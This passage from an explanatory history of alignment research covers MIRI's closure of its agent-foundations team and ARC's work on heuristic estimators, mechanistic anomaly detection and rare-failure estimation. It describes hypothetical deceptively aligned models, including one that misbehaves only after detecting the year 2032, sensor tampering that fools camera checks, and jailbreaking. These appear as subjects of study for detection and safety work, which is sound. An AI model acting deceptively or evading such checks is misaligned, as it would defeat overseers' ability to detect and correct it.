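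This is a reasonable case for a separate organisation, but none existed when the team left. In the following weeks, the person who drafted the letter was still helping to arrange sponsorship, and the researchers had not settled on a leader or a common agenda.

### Too slow, or wrong?

MIRI closed the team without saying that agent foundations had been a mistake. The newsletter refers only to results "within the relevant timeframes", and in December MIRI wrote that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". People in this debate made three different claims about the research, each with different consequences.

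| Claim | Would a long pause make the research worthwhile? | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| It is too slow for the time left | Yes, if the pause is long enough | MIRI |
| It is too hard for people as they are | Only if people become smarter during the pause | Soares and Yudkowsky |
| It starts from the wrong concepts | No, unless someone replaces the concepts | A critic on LessWrong, about MIRI's assumptions |

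Agent-foundations research could be sound and still be too slow, but whether it was too slow depended on the deadline, which MIRI was trying to push back through policy. MIRI wrote in its January update that technical work might not have time to succeed unless policy efforts gained more time. Closing the team therefore made sense only if MIRI thought a long enough pause was unlikely, or that other work would use the time better. The update supports the first explanation, since MIRI described its policy efforts there as very unlikely to succeed.

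The speed of the research also depended partly on MIRI. Soares's estimate of a century was for a very small group, and he had allowed that fifty people might succeed. Bourgon acknowledged in a footnote to the January update that MIRI had not tried to enlarge the agent-foundations team in 2021 or 2022. MIRI might not have found fifty suitable people, but nobody had tested how fast a well-staffed field would progress.

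The critic who doubted MIRI's concepts wanted more theoretical work. In a comment on the January update, this person argued that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. In the late nineteenth century, physicists spent decades searching for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the pieces of special relativity but never completed the theory. The critic thought that alignment might look equally stuck until someone with different concepts came along, perhaps within ten years, and that MIRI should not conclude from its own difficulties that further effort was hopeless.

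The example is a fair warning against extrapolating from slow progress, since conceptual advances often come suddenly. But it also reflects selection bias, because historians write more about problems that were solved than about those that absorbed decades of work and never were. Someone deciding in 2024 could not know which kind of problem alignment was. MIRI also forecast a short time to AGI, and a breakthrough that may come at any time is less likely to come within nine years than within fifty.

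Another commenter, who had disagreed with MIRI about strategy since 2011, thought it had been overconfident then that it could solve alignment quickly and was just as overconfident now that nobody could. The commenter supported something like a pause anyway. They saw about a 50% chance of losing most of the future's value through failed alignment, and about a 50% chance of losing it even if alignment succeeded. On these estimates, the case for a pause does not depend on MIRI's pessimism about research. A MIRI staff member replied that their own case did depend on it, and that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought alignment might be solved in time.

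Later testimony from inside MIRI also fits "too slow" better than "wrong" as a description of the agent-foundations research. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, called the agent-foundations team a "slam dunk at the time". He said it had done a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. But he described a large research push in 2020 and 2021 as the right bet that had produced essentially nothing. His praise of the team is one colleague's opinion of its influence on other researchers, not evidence that its ideas would have made an AI system safe.

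A fuller answer would need to explain which problems the team had solved, which it had not, and why. The first commenter under the June newsletter asked for such a postmortem. Without one, people outside MIRI had to guess what the closure meant for their own work. One reader of the January update said that MIRI's "giving up" had demoralised many young people who might have worked on alignment, and that this was probably a net loss. Another, who had also found MIRI's retreat demoralising but intended to keep working on the problem, replied that people should do what they think will work and not hide their doubts to keep others trying.

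## 2022–2024: ARC looks for a formal account of explanation

ARC was doing more conceptual research while MIRI was giving up on it. By the end of 2022, ARC hoped to solve ELK by looking at the reasons behind a reporter's answers, but nobody had a definition of "reason" that a computer could apply. ARC spent most of the next two years looking for one. Its evaluations team, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities, became a separate organisation called METR in 2023.

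Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, started from the way mathematicians often estimate something they cannot prove, which is to treat two quantities as independent until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. Terence Tao had described this rule in much the same terms in a 2012 post, and Neyman wrote in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), that the post was perhaps the closest earlier attempt to formalise such reasoning. Mathematicians applied the rule by judgment, but ARC wanted a version that a program could apply.

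### A best guess that arguments can change

A proof checker is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a supposed proof, and reports whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues wanted a similar program for weaker arguments, which they called a heuristic estimator. It takes a precisely defined quantity, such as the average output of a computation, together with a set of arguments, and returns its best guess. With no arguments, it returns a default guess. Each argument describes some structure in the computation, and the estimator revises its guess accordingly. Like a proof checker, it does not look for arguments itself, so the quality of its guess depends on the arguments that people or other programs supply.

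A simple example is a computation that joins two bits with AND, so that it outputs 1 only if both bits are 1. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without information about how the bits are related, the estimator presumes that they are independent and multiplies the probabilities, which gives $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. Pointing out that the computation produces the second bit by copying the first raises the estimate to 1/2, because both bits are then 1 whenever the first one is. If the second bit were always the opposite of the first, the estimate would fall to 0.

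The same thing happens in larger computations. If the output is 1 only when ten apparently unrelated fair bits are all 1, the default estimate of the chance that it is 1 is 1 in 1,024. An argument that two of the bits are almost always equal roughly doubles that estimate. In a small circuit from Christiano and colleagues with three input bits, treating every step as independent gives a 47 per cent chance that the output is 1. The true figure is 25 per cent, because two of the steps share an input.

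Their main example from number theory is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. Near a large number $N$, about one number in $\ln N$ is prime, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, so near 10,000 about one in nine is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true for about one number in 85 there. Twin primes become rarer as the numbers grow, but so slowly that the expected number of pairs up to $N$, roughly $N/\ln^2 N$, grows without limit. The presumption of independence therefore gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs.

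The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that are one apart. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair, and correcting for this brings the estimate down to almost nothing. For twin primes, the same correction raises the estimate, because the number two places after an odd prime is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lower the estimate, and the net effect is an increase of about 30 per cent. No other sizeable correction is known, but without a proof nobody can rule one out.

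An estimated probability of 1 does not mean certainty, because it leaves out the chance that someone will notice a new connection. For example, the presumption of independence gives a probability of 1 that the cubes of two positive integers can add up to a third cube, but they never do. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, so the solutions are not independent. Accounting for this changes the estimate from 1 to 0.

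Christiano and colleagues thought such reversals were unusual. From a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than three-quarters of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously. Without a formal estimator, the only test of each argument was whether they found it convincing.

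MIRI's logical induction also assigns probabilities to unproved statements, but it learns them from which earlier statements turned out to be true. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that showing it the twin-prime argument would not change its estimate. It would start to rely on arguments of that kind only after they had made good predictions. ARC wanted to know what makes the argument good in the first place.

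### Six properties that were hard to combine

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a reasonable heuristic estimator should have, but they did not have an estimator. They could state two of the properties, those on irrelevant arguments and independence, only informally.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number is that number |
| Linearity | The estimate of $aX + bY$ is $a$ times the estimate of $X$ plus $b$ times the estimate of $Y$ |
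| Respect for proofs | Given a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate is never below 0, whatever the other arguments |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on a quantity does not change its estimate |
| Order and repetition | Repeating or rearranging the arguments does not change the estimate |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument connects $X$ and $Y$, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of their estimates |

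Some of these properties are easy to satisfy. For example, an estimator that returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds respects proofs. But suppose $A$ and $B$ are two bits with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything about them. The estimator gives a probability of 1/2 to the claim that both are 1, because the only proven bounds are 0 and 1. It also gives 1/2 to each of the other three combinations. Exactly one of the four must be true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 2, which violates linearity. The estimator also ignores independence.

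The paper's best candidate, cumulant propagation, goes beyond the simple AND calculation by also tracking how pairs and larger groups of variables vary together. An argument lists the groups worth tracking, and the estimator treats any other group as having no connection. Cumulant propagation has every property in the table except respect for proofs.

The trouble is easiest to see with three quantities, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, which all have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Covariance measures how closely two quantities move together, and here it is 0.9 between $X$ and $Y$ and also 0.9 between $Y$ and $Z$. Nobody has computed it for $X$ and $Z$, so the estimator takes it to be 0. Multiplying out the square then gives this estimate for the average of $(X - 2Y + Z)^2$:

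$$1 + 4 + 1 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2(0) = -1.2$$

The average of a square cannot be negative, so this estimate must be wrong. $X$ and $Z$ are both strongly correlated with $Y$, so they are probably correlated with each other. The natural guess for their covariance is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which changes the estimate to 0.42. This correction is better than replacing every negative estimate of this kind with 0, which would throw away all the information that went into it. Simple versions of that rule also break linearity.

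Christiano and colleagues could make this repair for pairs by using more computing time, but for larger groups they knew of no repair that avoided an exponential slowdown. They could build an estimator that was fast and used partial information, or one that respected even simple proofs, but did not know how to build one that did both.

Even an ideal estimator could be misled by valid arguments. Suppose three numbers are each either 1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. Someone proves that one of them is 1, so the estimate rises to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has made the estimate worse. This will sometimes happen by chance, but a person who chooses which numbers to reveal can make it happen on purpose. A debate between two such people does not always help, because one side may have facts that move the estimate more. For a neural network,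 a computer would have to search for the arguments, so ARC would need a search that did not favour one conclusion.

### Why neither tests nor proofs would do

Developers learn about a network mostly by running it on many examples. If a program outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1. Christiano and colleagues granted that such a test is more convincing than a heuristic argument, which may leave out something important. But the test does not show why the program outputs 1, and it would give the same result if someone had made the code unreadable. ELK depends on the reason for an output, because the footage alone cannot show whether the diamond is safe. ARC therefore wanted an estimator that predicts a computation's behaviour from its structure instead of extrapolating from behaviour already observed.

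Proofs work from structure, but they have to exclude every possible exception. Christiano and colleagues imagined fifteen balls on a frictionless pool table. All start at random places on the left half, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. If the balls' movements are treated as independent, their positions soon spread out evenly, and after twenty seconds the chance that most of them are on the left is almost exactly 50 per cent.

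Proving a figure like this would require accounting for every way the balls' movements might be coordinated. For example, if all the balls start out far enough apart and moving almost parallel to the line down the middle, they never collide and never leave the left half. This is so unlikely that it barely changes the estimate, but a proof has to deal with it and with any pattern nobody has thought of.

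Christiano and colleagues suspected that many true statements have no proof because there is no pattern for a proof to use. For example, if a function produces 0s and 1s with no pattern, it is almost certain that, at every point after the first hundred outputs, more than 1 per cent of the outputs so far are 1s. Parts of a neural network might be like this too, in which case their combined effect would be easy to estimate but impossible to prove.

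ARC thought that formal proofs of precise claims about interesting behaviour in large networks were out of reach. Interpretability does not require certainty, but it usually requires that people can understand the result, and a network may use concepts people have no words for. A heuristic argument does not have to be certain or understandable to people. In 2024 ARC described its research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification, which uses proofs to check how a program behaves.

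### Counting the surprise that remains

ARC needed a way to measure how good an explanation is. For example, a complete list of a program's outputs proves that it always outputs 1, but doesn't help the reader understand why. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues suggested adding how surprising the behaviour still is after the explanation to how surprising the explanation itself is. By 2024, ARC was calling this surprise accounting.

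The surprise of an event with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit of surprise, and ten heads in a row have ten.

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise left in the behaviour} + \text{surprise in the explanation}$$

Suppose a program takes 20 bits as input and always outputs 1. Its last step is XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. By default, each output looks like a coin toss, so getting 1 on all 1,048,576 possible inputs is as surprising as getting that many heads in a row. That is over a million bits of surprise. Checking every input removes the surprise from the outputs, but each check contains its own one-bit coincidence, so the total surprise is still over a million bits.

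A short explanation is that the last step compares one of the program's input bits with the same bit inverted, so the two always differ. If the second bit could have been any of the 20 input bits, inverted or not, then getting this one out of 40 possibilities is a coincidence of about 5.3 bits. Nothing else about the behaviour is surprising, so the total falls from over a million bits to about five. This fits the intuition that the explanation shows why the program always outputs 1.

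The calculation depends on a list of 40 alternatives, and nobody has such a list for a trained network. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues used an explanation's length as a rough substitute for measuring how surprising it was, though they did not think this could be exactly right, since some steps are more surprising than others. In its late 2024 overview, ARC still called surprise accounting an informal framework with many missing details.

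One difficulty is that some weights may have no explanation except that training adjusted them to fit an average. The overview's example is the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess. It follows somehow from the rules, but players learn it from experience, and there may be no short argument for it. A useful measure would have to allow for such facts without letting an explanation treat every fact as unexplainable.

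### Flagging the diamond that appears for the wrong reason

ARC's main plan for applying explanations to ELK was mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an output that looks good but that the model produced for a different reason than usual. It does not require the model to answer questions. In ARC's account, $M$ is the model, $D$ is the set of situations it was trained on, $L(x, M(x))$ is its loss on a situation $x$, and $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$ is the heuristic estimate of a quantity $Y$ given a set of arguments $\Pi$. For the vault, a simplified loss could be 0 if the camera shows the diamond in its place and 1 if it does not.

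1. The owners collect situations that they trust, for example ones in which a weak AI system runs the vault and keeps the diamond safe. The average loss on these is close to 0.
2. A computer searches for arguments that explain this success, which means that $\mathbb{G}(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x, M(x))] \mid \Pi)$ is also close to 0.
3. When the AI system proposes a new plan $x^*$, the owners first check that the camera would show the diamond, so that the actual loss is 0.
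4. They then compute $\mathbb{G}(L(x^*, M(x^*)) \mid \Pi)$, which is the loss they would expect if the model worked only for the reasons in $\Pi$. If this is also close to 0, the usual reasons account for the footage. If it is close to 1, they do not, and the owners reject the plan.

In ARC's 2021 example, two linked neurons represent the diamond being in the room after ten minutes and after eleven. Suppose a third neuron follows the later one and determines what the camera shows. In the trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because it was there a minute earlier and nobody moved it, and the arguments describe this chain. Under a plan with hidden tampering, the diamond neurons are off, but the footage still shows a diamond because another part of the network predicts that a screen will play a film of one. Given only the usual chain, the estimator predicts an empty room, so its estimate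 of the loss is close to 1 and the owners get a warning.

The owners do not need to know which neuron, if any, stands for the diamond. They also do not need examples of the tampering or a translation of the model's concepts into their own. This avoids the problem that had caused ARC's ideas for better training data to fail, which was that a model's picture of the world might contain nothing corresponding to a diamond. ARC also hoped to use the method against deceptive alignment, where a model that detects it has left training might start to produce its outputs in a different way.

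The plan depends heavily on how much the explanation covers. If $\Pi$ included the model's whole computation, it would explain the film on the screen as well as it explains the real diamond, and nothing would look unusual. $\Pi$ must therefore contain only what is needed to explain the trusted cases, so ARC needed a measure that penalises long explanations. If $\Pi$ is too narrow, the method will flag harmless novelties, such as a diamond that stays in place because of a new kind of lock. The method also assumes the trusted cases are safe. If someone had tampered with the camera in several of them without being noticed, the explanation would have to cover the tampering, and the owners would then treat it as normal.

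What ARC called safe distillation would estimate the answers of a model that the owners trust but that is too slow to use, rather than only give them a warning. A fast model $f$ and the slow model $s$ give similar answers in training, and a computer looks for arguments that explain why. On a new input, the estimator uses those arguments and a record of the fast model's computation to estimate what the slow model would have answered, without running it. If the reason for the agreement no longer applies, the estimate can differ from the fast model's answer. ARC offered only a sketch of this method too, because it had no estimator to put into the formulas.

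### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

ARC continued to look for properties that would narrow the search. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from ideal Bayesian reasoning. A reasoner who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise her estimate should raise it today, so she can never predict which way she will change her mind. Most of the work dated from 2023, and Christiano had left ARC by the time the paper appeared.

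Their running example is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. Someone who has not calculated any of the digits should guess 4.5 for each, the average of 0 to 9, and 90 for the sum. The digit for $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, so the estimate becomes 90.5. The digit for $\sqrt{102}$ is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. At each stage, the person knows that her estimate will probably change but has no reason to expect a rise rather than a fall.

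Christiano and colleagues first tried to state this in terms of the estimator's guesses about itself. Their simpler condition is called iterated estimation:

$$\mathbb{G}(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi') = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi') \quad \text{whenever } \Pi' \text{ is part of } \Pi$$

An estimator given only some of the arguments must predict that its estimate after receiving all of them will equal its current one. In the example, after receiving only the calculation for $\sqrt{101}$, it should predict that its estimate will be 90.5 after it also receives the calculation for $\sqrt{102}$.

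A more elaborate condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's other estimates give no clue to its error. Suppose a weather forecaster's temperature forecasts tend to be too low whenever she forecasts high humidity. She could improve them by adding a little to the temperature on those days, so she had not made full use of what she knew. Let $e = Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$ be the estimator's error on a quantity $Y$ after it has seen the arguments in $\Pi$. For any other quantity $X$, and any sets of arguments $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ that are part of $\Pi$, the condition is:

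$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(X \mid \Pi_1) \times e \mid \Pi_2\big) = 0$$

Both conditions involve the estimator's estimates of its own output, which causes two problems. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation with a special rule that recognises questions about its own output and returns its current estimate, without being any better at estimating. A useful estimator would also be a complicated program, so it would be hard to work out its estimates of its own output and check whether it met the conditions.

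Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an objective version, which they called accuracy. It replaces the outer estimate with a real average over a known collection of problems $\mathcal{D}$. In its simplest form, it requires the errors to average out to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \mathcal{D}}[Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)] = 0$$

A stronger form also requires that the errors be uncorrelated with some chosen predictor, a number known for each problem, like the forecaster's humidity. Anyone who can average over the problems can test this, and a special rule for self-referring questions does not help.

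Christiano and colleagues rejected accuracy after trying it on two problems. One was to estimate the average product of several quantities that follow bell curves and may be correlated. If each has an average of 0, the exact answer is a sum over all the ways of dividing the quantities into pairs, and twenty quantities can be paired in more than 650 million ways. They wanted a quick estimate whose errors were uncorrelated with a small set of simple predictors. They proved that computing one is #P-hard if the estimate has to be a weighted sum of the predictors. That makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. They conjectured that other accurate estimates were no easier to compute. Approximately accurate estimates could be computed efficiently under some assumptions, but the researchers did not know whether this was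 true in general.

The other problem was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, which is calculated by choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products for every possible choice. Linear regression gave accurate estimates for three predictors, but there were obstacles here too. An estimator is only useful if it runs quickly. Accuracy was hard to achieve even with a few simple arguments, so ARC could not reasonably demand it of an estimator handling arguments about a whole neural network. The paper left open how to state properly that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

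### Vaintrob's objection

By late 2024, ARC had proposed several uses for explanations and listed desirable properties, but it had no estimator. A diagram in ARC's overview placed heuristic explanations at the bottom, supporting mechanistic anomaly detection and the estimation of rare failures, which in turn supported ELK and alignment. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, thought ARC relied too heavily on this one idea.

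Vaintrob considered heuristic arguments a productive subject, but he objected in a comment on the overview that no result supported placing them at the root of everything else. He compared the diagram to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's belief that all of physics can be built on cellular automata, which are grids of cells like the Game of Life. Cellular automata can be interesting, and even useful to physicists, without being the basis of a theory of everything. Likewise, it may be worth studying when two parts of a network are independent, but this does not mean that independence determines which interpretation of the network is better.

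He also thought that surprise accounting began too late, because it might measure how much a given interpretation of a system explains but did not show how to find one. He asked what independence assumption would describe the way an image model recognises or generates the random texture of a cat's fur. ARC had no proposal, and he thought a healthy field should have at least some ideas at that level of detail. He wanted ARC to work more closely with interpretability researchers and to test its assumptions on real models.

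An ARC researcher called this probably the best critique of the agenda since work on heuristic explanations began, and did not claim to have fully answered it. The researcher separated ARC's position into four commitments and stated a different level of confidence in each.

| Commitment | ARC researcher's confidence |
|---|---|
| Explanations should be mathematical, not stories that people tell about a network | Comfortable defending it |
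| Something like surprise accounting should decide which explanations are valid | Quite promising |
| Explanations should be loosely based on presuming independence | A reasonable best guess |
| An estimator should satisfy specific properties like those in the 2022 and 2024 papers | Probably too specific, and ARC had focused on it too much |

In the reply, the researcher's main argument for a mathematical approach was that stories cannot cover concepts people have no words for, and that today's models may already have some. The researcher added that interpretability had so far done little to outperform simpler methods on practical tasks. A network may be very complicated, but a simple automatic procedure trained it one small step at a time, so the researcher thought a similar procedure might find explanations of it.

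Vaintrob answered that practical success was the wrong test for a young science, since it would have denied Charles Darwin credit until somebody used his theory to breed better crops. He argued that interpretability had already made real discoveries, such as the rough form of some mechanisms that networks use for copying and arithmetic. He agreed that good explanations would probably be mathematical, but thought that successful mathematical theories usually grow out of close study of particular systems. Another commenter doubted whether some of the discoveries he cited went beyond what people would have guessed without looking inside a network.

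The critic shared much of ARC's broad aim, and the argument left that aim intact. But ARC was now least willing to defend the properties of an ideal estimator, which had taken up much of the work since 2022. The researcher said that ARC should avoid getting too attached to properties it could not connect to a specific use, and should look for concrete cases that could test its intuitions.

Vaintrob later took back part of his criticism. He had thought that ARC was confusing logic with statistics, and that no single theory could combine the two. He changed his mind after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which convinced him of the importance of what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that a very surprising behaviour in a program always has a reason in its structure.

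A program might always output 0 because it tests cases of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and outputs 0 whenever the conjecture holds. Another possible reason is that it outputs something else only if a long, random-looking string consists entirely of zeros, which is so improbable that it never occurs. A general account of why programs behave as they do would have to cover both logical reasons like the first and statistical reasons like the second.

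Vaintrob partly blamed ARC's presentation for the misunderstanding. He thought the twin-prime example in particular misled mathematicians, because the real theory of prime numbers looks nothing like the combination of small logical and statistical steps that ARC had in mind. If someone who had worked at ARC for three months could miss a basic part of its reasoning, outside readers probably missed it too.

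His change of mind supports the claim that ARC's question was coherent, but he did not think ARC's results showed that its approach was productive. He expected any fully general version of it to fail, because some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a program's behaviour from anyone without the key. He advised ARC to spend less time on universal questions and more on particular systems with known assumptions, and believed it was already moving in that direction.

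## 2024–2025: Estimating rare failures, and objections to ARC's plan

ARC had just tried testing its assumptions on real models for the first time when Vaintrob urged it to do so. In October 2024 it published an experiment on low-probability estimation, or estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in random tests. In *Low probability estimation in language models*, ARC called this its first empirical paper and said the technique might help against the worst behaviour of AI systems, including deceptive alignment. The task suited ARC because anyone with enough computing power can check such an estimate against the true frequency.

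### Failures that random tests miss

In *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If none of the test inputs suggests that date, the model passes every test, however many there are.

The same problem arises without any deception. Suppose a model fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the failure, and if they don't, testers can't tell the failure rate from zero. But a widely used system may handle ten billion requests, and would then fail about ten times. It will fail more often if people look for inputs that cause failures, as they do when they "jailbreak" a chatbot.

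Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the problem in terms of a model $M$, a precisely specified distribution of inputs $D$, and a test $C$ that returns 1 if an output is of the kind in question and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1]$$

efficiently, even when the probability is far too small for random sampling.

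To catch the model that waits for 2032, developers could choose a distribution wide enough to include, at least rarely, any input the model might meet after release. For example, suppose one part in a billion of this distribution consists of realistic situations from after release, and the model would cause a catastrophe in 1 per cent of them. The probability of catastrophe under the whole distribution is then at least one in a hundred billion. If developers could show that the true probability was well below that, they would rule out this failure without knowing what triggers it. They would need very accurate estimates of very small probabilities, and a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model could never meet it by accident, because even a few harmless accidents would obscure so small a probability.

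Developers could also train against the estimate. If it depends smoothly on the weights, they can add it to the loss as a penalty, as ARC had considered doing with dishonest reporters, and gradient descent will reduce it along with the model's ordinary errors. In adversarial training, the usual alternative, developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and add them to the training data, so they can correct only the failures they find. Training against an estimate based on the network's internal workings could, in principle, make a failure less likely even if nobody has an example of it. However, the estimate would have to stay accurate during training, because gradient descent can lower a flawed estimate by exploiting the flaw without fixing the failure.

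### The experiment

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. In the experiment, the models always chose the highest-scoring token. The "failure" was harmless and consisted of choosing one particular token that the model almost never chose.

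The researchers defined eight kinds of input, including strings of hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code, English words, Spanish words, and capital letters following "He screamed". They drew nearly all the tokens independently at random, so most of the text was nonsense. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities. For nearly every combination of model and kind of input, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times per target, too few for random sampling to be useful. They developed the methods on four kinds of input and tested the finished versions on the other four, with similar results.

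Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If an input $x$ has probability $p(x)$ under the original distribution and $q(x)$ under the altered one, each time it produces the rare output counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of an occurrence. For example, an input that comes up once in a billion draws from the original distribution and once in a hundred from the altered one counts as one ten-millionth of an occurrence. The resulting estimate is right on average, provided that the altered distribution can produce every input that leads to the rare output.

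Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, the simpler of the two, works out how much each possible token at each position tends to raise the target's score, then samples the helpful ones more often. It chooses each token independently, so it misses cases where two tokens matter only in combination, as when a model gives the target a high score only if the last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling handles such cases by taking a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that raise the target's score. Wu and Hilton adapted it from a technique for finding jailbreaks.

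The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal state without looking for an input that produces the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the one based on ARC's work on heuristic explanations, relies on the presumption of independence. Suppose an output requires two unrelated coincidences that each happen once in 10,000 inputs, and so happen together once in 100 million. A sample of 65,000 inputs will probably not include both together, but it will include each one about six times, and multiplying their frequencies gives an estimate of the output's probability.

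The method applies the same idea to the numbers that a model computes just before it scores the tokens.

1. It records these numbers for about 65,000 random inputs.
2. It finds the direction in which the smallest change, relative to how much the numbers normally vary, would make the model choose the target.
3. It splits each record into a part along that direction and a remainder.
4. It treats the two parts as independent and combines every part with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial records.
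5. It calculates what share of these would make the model choose the target.

Sorting the records first makes the last step fast, so the method takes little more time than running the model 65,000 times.

Gaussian Logit Difference is a simple method that Wu and Hilton included for comparison. It measures how far the target's score is below the highest score on each input and assumes that these gaps follow a bell curve.

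### Search wins

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

which is 0 for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio between the two numbers. An estimate ten times too low costs about 6.7, while one ten times too high costs about 1.4. The loss is undefined for an estimate of 0, and several methods often returned 0. The researchers therefore passed each method's results through a formula that they had fitted to the true probabilities, which turned the zeros into small positive numbers. The table shows the average loss, where lower is better. The constant is the best single guess for all targets, which is about what random sampling could achieve.

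| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The methods that search for bad inputs did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the method based on heuristic explanations, and all of them did better than random sampling. Quadratic Logit Decomposition had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input, Spanish words in the one-layer model. It fell further behind the random-walk search as the number of layers grew. The random walk was the better search method on the larger models, probably because those models depend more on how tokens interact.

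The losses do not reflect one advantage of ARC's method, which could use the same 65,000 runs for all 256 targets, while the search methods had to start again for each one. When Wu and Hilton gave ARC's method many more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind the search methods, so more computing power would not have closed the gap. Its main fault was therefore the assumption that the two parts of each record were independent.

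David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, was asked about the paper in *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* and called it "a negative result about our agenda", though not a conclusive one. That seems fair. The method is a crude version of what ARC had in mind, since it makes one independence assumption about one layer and has no way of finding better assumptions.

The experiment also could not include the cases that interested ARC most. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Searching for an input that produces a particular code is hopeless, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. The researchers knew the true probabilities only for outputs that had already come up in a few billion random inputs, so every target in the experiment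 had inputs that a search could find. A deceptively aligned model might be more like the hash, if it misbehaves only after recognising something that testers cannot fake.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the same models and inputs. They objected to the formula that corrected the zeros, because fitting it requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the formula, the search methods often estimated 0 for the rarest tokens, and ARC's method overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

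Parulekar and Liu's own method starts with artificial internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this until some states produce it. It then multiplies the shares that survived each round. If one state in ten survives each of nine rounds, the estimate is one in a billion. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with ARC's on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, ARC's method beat theirs because it tends to overestimate rather than underestimate. So the advantage of searching in 2024 depended partly on the correction, and methods that use a model's internal state look more promising than the original losses suggest. For the rarest tokens even the "true" probabilities are noisy, since an output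 with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

All of these results concern single tokens, which a developer could block. The behaviour that worries ARC would involve long outputs and actions in the outside world. Wu and Hilton suggested that another model could judge such behaviour, for example by checking a program for bugs, which would give a vaguely defined event a definite probability.

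### Where ELK sits in the plan

Hilton's overview for the Alignment Research Center, also published in October 2024, explains what the rare-failure estimates were for. ELK had been ARC's main problem in 2021. By 2024 ARC had two main problems, ELK and alignment robustness, meaning that a system stays aligned on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Deceptive alignment is the standard example of a robustness failure. The table lists the parts of the plan, starting with the one the others depend on.

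| Part of the plan | What it would do | What it would help with |
|---|---|---|
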